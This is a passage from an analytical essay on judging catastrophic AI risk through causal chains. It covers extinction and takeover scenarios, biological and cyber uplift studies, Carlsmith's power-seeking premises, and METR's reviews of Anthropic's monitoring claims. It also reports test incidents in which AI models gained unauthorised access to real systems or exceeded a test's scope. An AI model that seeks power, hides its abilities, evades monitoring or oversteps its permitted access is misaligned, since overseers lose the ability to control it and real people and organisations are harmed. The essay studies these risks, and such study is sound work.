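| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Control engineers, roboticists |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Psychologists, fraud and counter-intelligence investigators |
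| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | Power engineers, people who run data centres and make chips |

The four capabilities are probably related, since an AI that could plan well enough to take over a chemical industry would probably also be good at deception. Multiplying four small probabilities as if they were independent would therefore probably give too low a figure. Vermeer himself thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

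Judging each route separately also leaves out combinations. The team acknowledged that a realistic attacker might combine several methods, so a disease would not have to be as deadly if nuclear weapons struck the survivors. They also noted that a small remaining population could die out in the next natural disaster. Both points make it less reassuring that some people would survive any one attack.

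### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these three routes, and that people can't expect to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. It also argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength, or by manipulating or paying people, and could then cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

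The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The bombing led to surrender because the German army had already invaded and could enforce the surrender. Germany also lost control of the country five years later. An AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to do better at keeping power. "The AI takes control" is therefore a causal chain of its own, and historians and political scientists would have as much to contribute to analyzing it as computer scientists.

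One commenter on the reply defended RAND by arguing that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools, and asked the Observatory for an example of a strategy RAND had missed. This is a good defence of the method. Specialists can find the step that fails in a scenario, as the RAND team did with farmland and fallout, but only if its proponent describes the steps. The limits the team found also apply to anyone who wants to use today's warheads, whether or not they are in charge.

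But some of those limits apply only if the AI acts quickly. An AI with secure control could order a bigger arsenal, a possibility Geist raised. It could also keep its human maintainers alive until robots could replace them, so the fourth requirement in the table would not hold it back for long. RAND's study is fairly good evidence that an AI would find it hard to exterminate humanity quickly and from a position of weakness. It is much weaker evidence about the total risk of extinction, which includes routes the team did not examine.

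The two sides are also partly arguing about different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses any realistic way to regain influence over its future. Each outcome needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest, so showing that an AI could seize power would not show that everyone would then die. The Observatory, however, already counts losing control as most of the catastrophe.

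### A biological misuse scenario in stages

Researchers have most often measured a less extreme scenario, in which a person uses AI to help start an epidemic. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reduces it to a hazard (an AI model with the relevant knowledge), an event (the release of a harmful agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Dividing these stages into slightly smaller steps shows how many fields the scenario crosses.

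| Stage | Main question | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Would anyone with this aim choose biology over other weapons? | Terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts |
| AI assistance | Does the AI give help that the person could not get elsewhere, despite its safeguards? | People who test AI models |
| Laboratory work | Can the person do what the work requires? | Virologists, people who train laboratory beginners |
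| Spread | How far and how fast would the disease travel? | Epidemiologists |
| Response | How soon would health services notice it and slow it down? | Public health officials, vaccine makers |
| Wider effects | Would food supplies and public order hold? | Agricultural economists, emergency planners |

A computer scientist could easily misjudge the laboratory stage. Language models now beat most specialists on written tests of virology, and beginners who use them gain some of that ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in 2026 that, on biology tasks done at a computer, beginners with access to models were about four times as accurate as beginners without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the tests leave out tacit knowledge, such as the ability to see that an experiment has gone wrong, so someone who knows only these results might be too quick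 to conclude that the beginners could now do an expert's job.

A biologist could be just as wrong about the AI stage. For example, one might ask a public model a dangerous question, get a refusal, and conclude that the safeguards work, without knowing that people can cheaply remove them from models whose weights anyone can download. Another may judge AI by a year-old model, although the field changes a lot in a year.

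In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, one sceptic argues that language models add nothing important to ordinary sources of information, that building a biological weapon takes real-world expertise AI can't supply, and that even capable groups avoid such weapons because they are hard to protect oneself against and internationally banned. Judging the first claim takes expertise in testing AI, the second in biology, and the third in history and terrorism research. All three may be right, but one person is unlikely to be well placed to judge them all.

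Even a classification of risks can go wrong when it spans several fields. Chin groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one category, described as linear and as mostly affecting those directly involved. That description may suit a chemical attack, but an epidemiologist would object that a contagious disease spreads faster as more people catch it, and mostly harms people who had nothing to do with the attack.

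Broad surveys of AI risk hide the divisions between fields. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that a study in the medical journal *The Lancet* lists malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to health. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of this threat is low and its potential harm extreme. Such ratings are useful for deciding what to study, but anyone who rates a whole misuse scenario is judging some matters outside their own field, and a single rating doesn't show which ones.

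### What happened in the laboratory

*Uplift* is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful. Measuring it requires a comparison group without the AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory in 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 beginners attempted tasks that resemble parts of reconstructing a virus. Active Site gave them materials but very little instruction, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. Some of the models had their biological safeguards removed for the experiment.

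The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median predictions with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
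|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions ranked between those of the other two groups in accuracy. The people with the most laboratory knowledge made the worst predictions, which counts against the claim that each link in the causal chain needs its own specialist.

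The virologists' main error was to overestimate how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual share. They expected AI to raise this to 40%, a proportionally smaller rise than the superforecasters expected. Perhaps people who do a procedure every week forget how much they had to learn first. If so, the right specialist for this link was someone who teaches beginners, and the virologists were slightly outside their field without noticing. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison rests on 17 virologists and a single trial. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

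The trial doesn't establish how much the models helped. The percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which is too few to detect a modest benefit but enough to count against the forecasts. If the true success rate with models were even 16%, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing so few successes. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with models did about 1.4 times as well as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 times as well (about a quarter worse) to 2.62 times as well.

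Other controlled studies also found that AI greatly improved written plans but had unclear effects on laboratory work. A 2025 laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues also found no significant benefit, but it had only ten participants. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, published in 2026, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a dangerous project. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

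By spring 2026 nobody appeared to have published a controlled laboratory trial with experienced biologists. This is a serious gap, because experienced people ask better questions and are more likely to notice when a model's answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners using models did worse than the models alone, so the beginners didn't use all the help the models could give. A biologist might use much more of it. The Active Site trial also used models from summer 2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are far more capable.

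### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Forecasters have also tried to estimate what this means for the risk of an epidemic. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the biological risk experts did. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that natural disease was the exception, with group medians of 1% and 0.85%. As with asteroids and volcanoes, the two groups came closest where they had a historical record to start from.

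In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

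A model from OpenAI had matched the virologists by April 2025, although most of the participants did not expect AI to do so until 2030 or later. The experts had underestimated the AI step in the causal chain, and a reader could conclude that the risk had already risen to 1.5%.

Later in 2025, the people who forecast the Active Site trial gave a lower estimate, a median risk of 0.3% for such an outbreak in 2028, even though models had passed the virology test by then and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. They were mostly different people from the earlier group, and more of them were superforecasters, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts. Someone who imagines AI matching a team of virologists may picture a world where much else has changed too, and so give a higher estimate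 than they would after a model had passed the test and the rest of the world looked the same.

After the trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what they would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models went differently:

- If 25% of the people with models succeeded, against 5% without, the median risk would be 0.7%.
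- If 50% of those with models succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk. This makes sense if the forecasters thought that other links in the causal chain, such as whether anyone wants to do it, also limit the risk. They expected such repeats to find success rates of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030 among people with AI models.

Experts had therefore expected AI to take longer to master the written tests than it did, and had overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. When an estimate multiplies these two forecasts, the errors partly cancel, so the product may have been closer to the truth than either forecast. But it would be unwise to count on this, because if models get better at guiding people through practical work, forecasters who have just learned to expect little from them may be slow to notice.

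The outbreak forecasts are almost impossible to check. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, someone who said 0.3% and someone who said 1.5% will both look right, because the first gave that outcome a probability only about 1% higher than the second did. Agreement among the forecasters also does little to show that they are right. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial results and each other's predictions, but in the first survey the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

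### Cyberattacks and infrastructure

Models of AI-assisted cyberattack split the risk into parts that are easier to check. Barrett, Murray and colleagues, who compared human and simulated experts on questions about ransomware, built nine such models in 2025. Each breaks an attack into steps and asks experts how a given score on a test of AI hacking ability would change four quantities. Roughly, the model then calculates

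yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(attack succeeds) × loss per success

If AI raises each of the first three factors by half and leaves the fourth unchanged, the yearly loss rises to about 3.4 times (1.5³) what it was, although no single change looks dramatic. In the nine models, AI made attacks more effective and faster and let attackers reach more targets, through mechanisms that varied by type of attack.

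No one profession can supply all four numbers. A penetration tester, who is hired to break into networks, can judge whether attacks succeed. A police analyst knows more about how many criminals there are, and an insurer knows more about what victims lose. The numbers also depend on each other. If AI draws in beginners, the number of attackers goes up but their average skill goes down, so a success rate based on last year's professionals would be too high. The experts need to know which attackers they are estimating for.

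Cyberattacks happen every day, so cybersecurity specialists get the feedback that biosecurity forecasters lack. Analysts could compare each part of the model with police records or insurance claims a year later, though many victims never report an attack. This comparison would be less informative about a rare attack that blacks out a whole country.

Attacks on infrastructure pass from the network to the machinery. RAND has run an exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. A computer scientist may assume that whoever controls the software controls the power station, while a power engineer knows which protective devices work without software and how long staff could run the plant by hand. But the engineer may judge each plant separately and not realise that forty of them installed the same update last week. The update could make all forty fail together, which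 is called a common-cause failure, and the engineer's local knowledge could then be misleading.

Progress in robotics would weaken two of the obstacles in the extinction study, because robots could give an AI physical reach and replace its human maintainers. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although RAND also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

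### When specialists can't share what they know

Specialists consulted about these scenarios may be unable or unwilling to share what they know. A virologist who finds the step at which a plan would fail has a good reason not to publish it, since doing so would help an attacker fix the plan. Officials who know how a country protects its nuclear weapons may not discuss the details, so few readers can check RAND's claim about strict safeguards. AI companies have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold some of what they learn about their models. Each specialist may therefore judge one link well without anyone seeing the whole causal chain.

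Secrecy also damages public argument. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to AI risk, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. He did not blame secrecy, but readers can't tell whether a scenario's details have been withheld or never existed, and sceptics reasonably suspect the latter. In the ABC News article that carries Coxon's remark, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismisses the arguments for such scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

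Researchers have found several partial ways around the problem, the simplest of which is to leave out the dangerous detail. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their analysis as deliberately non-operational, and discuss which barriers would have to fail but not how to defeat them. Vermeer's article likewise gives the quantity of gas that would overheat the planet without naming the gases. Readers can follow the logic of such an analysis but have little basis for judging how likely each step is.

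Active Site's participants worked with a substitute virus that is not known to cause disease, so the researchers could publish success rates without teaching anyone to make a dangerous one. Applying the results to dangerous viruses therefore requires a further inference, from success with the substitute to success with a dangerous virus. Most of the forecasters thought the two were strongly related, but nobody can safely run the trial that would prove it.

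Other groups have held private meetings and published only their conclusions. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and the pandemic that followed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* draws on a series of meetings about AI and other dangers, including biological and cyber ones. Such meetings can reveal disagreements between fields that no published paper would show, but outsiders have to trust the summary and can't tell who stayed silent because of a security clearance.

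Forecasting surveys are the neatest way to consult specialists without exposing dangerous details. An expert can estimate the probability of an epidemic, given that an AI has passed a certain test, without explaining how the attack would work. In principle, an analyst could then multiply the specialists' answers without seeing those details.

A number given without its assumptions can hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the person testing the AI assumes the attacker is a beginner with a month to spare, while the virologist assumes a graduate student with a year. Both could answer honestly, but multiplying their numbers would give a meaningless result. Specialists can prevent much of this by stating what they assumed about the attacker's training, time and money, which they can do without revealing a method.

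It would also help to let a few reviewers see the evidence for every link, as an investigator-in-charge does after a plane crash. They could publish the total and say which link worried them most. But few people could qualify, and those who did might well come from the same few agencies and laboratories. If they shared a mistaken assumption, hardly anyone outside the group could catch it.

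## Loss of control of AI, where some links have no specialists

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them, is the hardest case for the claim that a specialist should judge each link in a causal chain. A power engineer can say how long staff could run a plant by hand because people have done it, but nobody has practical experience of stopping an AI system that plans better than they do.

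### Six premises and their probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to set out this danger as a causal chain. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Such a system might seek power without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

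The table gives his six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report and give their own figures, and in 2023 it paid for 21 superforecasters to do the same.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Original estimate | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
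| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Harmful failures: some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
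| Catastrophe: losing power ruins humanity's long-term future | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Whole chain | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises to get 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. He had warned from the start that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that the total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he put low or high figures into every premise. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

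Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments. Their median total was about 3%, roughly in line with Carlsmith's, but the highest total was nearly four million times the lowest. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. If he had given 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%. The table leaves out one very low answer about catastrophe that may rest on a misreading. Nate Soares, who gave the highest total, appears only in the last row because he merged several premises.

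Reviewers with less extreme figures also ended up far apart. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, who both worked on AI risk, never differed by more than a factor of five on any premise, but their figures multiply to 44% and 0.4% respectively, a more than hundredfold difference. Neither was quite happy with his result. Garfinkel later said he would have guessed a couple of percent, and Kokotajlo, who suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, gave an overall estimate of 65%.

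Soares objected that people should list what has to go right for humanity to survive, instead of what has to go wrong. The choice matters if people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who lists five things that must all go right and gives each an 80% chance ends up with a 67% chance of disaster. Carlsmith tried rewording his argument positively and shortening it to three premises, and got about 5% each time. He admitted this was a weak check because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

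The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the three premises about building the systems, and much lower ones for the three about what happens afterwards. They mostly expected people to contain the damage, and doubted that losing power would be as bad as he thought. Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little in response, partly because nobody knows whether superforecasters' skill extends to questions decades ahead. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament had changed theirs about as little.

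### Who could judge each premise

No single reviewer could be a specialist on all six premises. Four of the twelve reviewers were philosophers, and most of the others worked on AI or its risks. An academic economist also wrote a review but didn't want it published. The published list shows nobody included as a specialist in computer security or in how organisations fail.

Economists could judge companies' incentives to use AI systems that plan and act for themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts on a related question, AI's effects on the economy, but a forecast of economic growth doesn't show whether companies will want such systems. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that they wouldn't, because collections of narrower tools might do the same work. Companies' use of AI agents has since answered much of this question.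 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and reviews companies' safety claims, studied the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were already using internally in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Alignment difficulty is a question for machine learning, and researchers in that field discuss it constantly, but they lack the kind of knowledge that a reactor engineer has about valves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" and complains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. An analyst can find many well-informed people to ask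 about this premise, but they have had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Whether small failures grow into trillion-dollar ones depends on security engineers and on the managers who decide how to respond to a warning. People who study organisations know a lot about such decisions. TEPCO responded to a calculation of a 15-metre wave by asking for more advice, and an AI company could respond to a worrying test result in much the same way. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for harmful failures rests partly on his pessimism about less cautious companies and international coordination, and specialists in both subjects could have tested that pessimism.

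The obvious people to ask about disempowerment are political scientists, military historians and the engineers who run infrastructure. RAND's extinction study covered some of the same ground without a historian on the team. Carlsmith cites history to show that societies can hold back a dangerous technology. For example, nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States, and fewer countries built nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. In a footnote he calls this only his impression of the history. Checking it would be one of the easiest ways to improve the argument, because a historian could do it fairly quickly.

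The last premise is a question for moral philosophers, and some were among the reviewers. The three philosophers who gave a figure all put it at 80% or more, while the other reviewers went as low as 50% and the superforecasters gave 40%. The philosophers' figures may be higher because they have thought harder about what would make a future valuable, or because philosophers who agree to review such a report tend to share certain views.

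### Forecasts of when the technology arrives

Researchers have surveyed people about timelines far more often than about the other premises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

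The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The 60% is close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070, though he was describing a somewhat different system. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

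Qualified people disagree more than the medians suggest. The panel had also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. When the institute repeated the question nine months later, 15% of those who answered both times had raised their rating by more than one level and 11% had lowered it by more than one, though they had all seen the same AI progress in between.

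Some of the panel's short-range forecasts probably won't hold up well. One question used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for a model reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

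Better measurements might not settle the argument. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, because people disagreed about whether AI that could do AI research would enormously accelerate progress. The answer affects the later premises too, since faster progress would leave governments and companies less time to respond to a warning.

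### An opponent that plans better than the experts

The main objection to consulting specialists about loss of control is that a more capable system could take a route none of them foresees. The Existential Risk Observatory made this point against RAND. An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and asking other amateurs wouldn't help them predict those moves.

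Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A reactor engineer's knowledge works because a valve doesn't look for the combination of failures that the engineer overlooked. A capable AI system might look for it, and could become the common cause of failure in safeguards that normally fail independently.

Expert reassurance is much weaker when specialists would miss most of the routes to power open to a more capable system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and a team of specialists would find it 80% of the time if it did. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a route exists falls to 17%. But if the team would recognise only 10% of the routes open to a more capable system, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 47%. Finding a route would still show that the danger is real, so specialists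 can do more to confirm the danger than to rule it out.

No AI system has ever disempowered humanity, so nobody has the feedback that makes expert intuition reliable. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years if seeking power openly were not yet worth the risk, so a period without incidents isn't very reassuring.

Much of the chain comes before any system outclasses everyone, and it raises ordinary questions that have specialists. These include whether a company would delay a profitable product because of an ambiguous test, how quickly anyone can build chip factories, and whether operators could cut off a data centre's power and what else would lose power if they did. The answers matter because raising the probability of disempowerment from 5% to 40% multiplies the total by eight, and much of that difference depends on how people would react to a disaster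 that had already cost a trillion dollars.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, compared misaligned AI to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, a very large military and, according to its critics, bad goals. Competition and correction usually keep such powers in check, and he expected much the same with AI. Specialists in international relations could judge how far the comparison holds. They might point out that states deter one another because each has cities to lose, but an AI system may have no "return address", as Carlsmith puts it.

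The reply works well for the incentives and for the early response to warnings. It works less well for later links in the chain, because the ordinary specialists have studied human opponents and crises that move at human speed. A historian may be right that governments have usually reacted within two years of a disaster, but that doesn't help if AI systems improve drastically in six months. Someone from machine learning has to tell the historian how much time to assume. And if a system is more capable than all the experts consulted, neither of them can say much about whether it would succeed.

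The claim that there is no record is also less true than it was in 2021. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

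Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the Mythos 5 model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Investigators have also studied the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Security specialists can study these cases, but the tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, so 9 in 43 does not estimate the rate in everyday use. The cases also fall many orders of magnitude short of a trillion dollars in damage and provide very little evidence about disempowerment. They may be more useful as evidence about detection. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four hacking cases, which dated from January 2026. The company found the transcripts in August while assembling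 material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review helped uncover the case.

### Slow harms that feed on each other

The chain in Carlsmith's argument has an order, which an analyst needs to give each specialist the right starting conditions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a kind of catastrophe that may have no such order. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and people discussing AI usually attribute it to a superintelligent system. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Greenhouse gas emissions do damage in a similar way, because individually trivial emissions add up to serious harm.

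Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which fabricated news and images have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms reinforce each other. For example, when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds by increasing it further.

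Suppose an analyst asks an economist about job losses, a security engineer about hijacked devices and a political scientist about surveillance. The economist can't estimate how bad unemployment will get without knowing how governments will respond, but the political scientist needs the unemployment estimate to predict that response. The chain rule still holds, but it requires events in sequence, so the analyst would have to divide the future into short periods and ask everyone the same questions for each one.

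Loops also magnify errors. Suppose each unit of economic harm causes 0.9 units of political harm, and each unit of political harm causes 0.9 units of further economic harm. An initial economic shock of one unit eventually grows to

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.3 units

If the economist and the political scientist each estimate 0.8 instead of 0.9, they get 2.8, about half the true figure. In a chain without a loop, the same two mistakes would make the answer only about a fifth too low. If both figures reached 1, the harm would never stop growing. The most important thing to know is therefore how close the loop is to that threshold, and no single field studies this.

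Specialists are still necessary, but they have to work on a shared model instead of sending in separate answers. Kasirzadeh recommends systems analysis, which researchers have used to study how shocks spread through financial markets and how the climate might reach tipping points. Physicists have measured much of what goes into a climate model, but nobody has comparable measurements of how public trust responds to fake videos. Kasirzadeh leaves setting the critical thresholds to others.

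The scenario is a thought experiment, and it has its own difficult link, the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, so it takes a strong argument to support that claim. The line between the two kinds of catastrophe is also blurry. Kasirzadeh cites Carlsmith as an example of the decisive view, but Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on sudden leaps in ability or on one system dominating the world. His disempowerment premise adds up the power-seeking of many systems, so it could come true slowly.

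### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some AI companies now write down why they think their systems won't cause a catastrophe, and consider outsiders' views of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all contexts without the company knowing. Others concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent serious harm if a model were misaligned.

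The claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", which are hard to combine for the reasons Morgan gives about expressing uncertainty in words. Several also depend on the same researchers and similar tests, so their errors are probably related. The company concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low"; the rating in its previous report was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers.

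In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

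The reasons for the review's conclusion matter more here than the conclusion itself. If limited ability is the link that keeps the overall risk low, the risk will rise as soon as a more capable model arrives, even if nothing else changes. The review therefore gives some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but very little about their successors.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's account of its evidence but couldn't investigate for themselves. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer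 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had shared other material as well as drafts of its report.

Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and would have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

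METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR had extensive non-public data for this review and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with more evidence available, much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how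 the evidence led to those conclusions.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. A catastrophe would harm those scientists too, but they gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they might balance speed and safety differently. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, which is otherwise very hard when the evaluators are among the few people who know the subject. Anthropic's objection about competitors is reasonable for details of how it trains its models, but less convincing for evidence about whether its monitoring works.

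METR is independent of Anthropic, but its reviewers come from much the same field as the people they review, so specialists from other fields could help. Fraud investigators know how dishonest employees get past internal controls, and auditors know how companies come to trust their own records too much. These specialists could judge whether the company would notice and act if training had given a model bad goals, though they couldn't tell whether it had. They would need the kind of access that METR's six staff now have.

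## Who investigates when an AI system causes an incident

When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the United States already had an agency with the staff and legal power to find out why. No such agency was responsible for investigating the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI decided how much outside investigators could see.

### The Tempe crash

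On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's findings, published in November 2019, drew on several fields.

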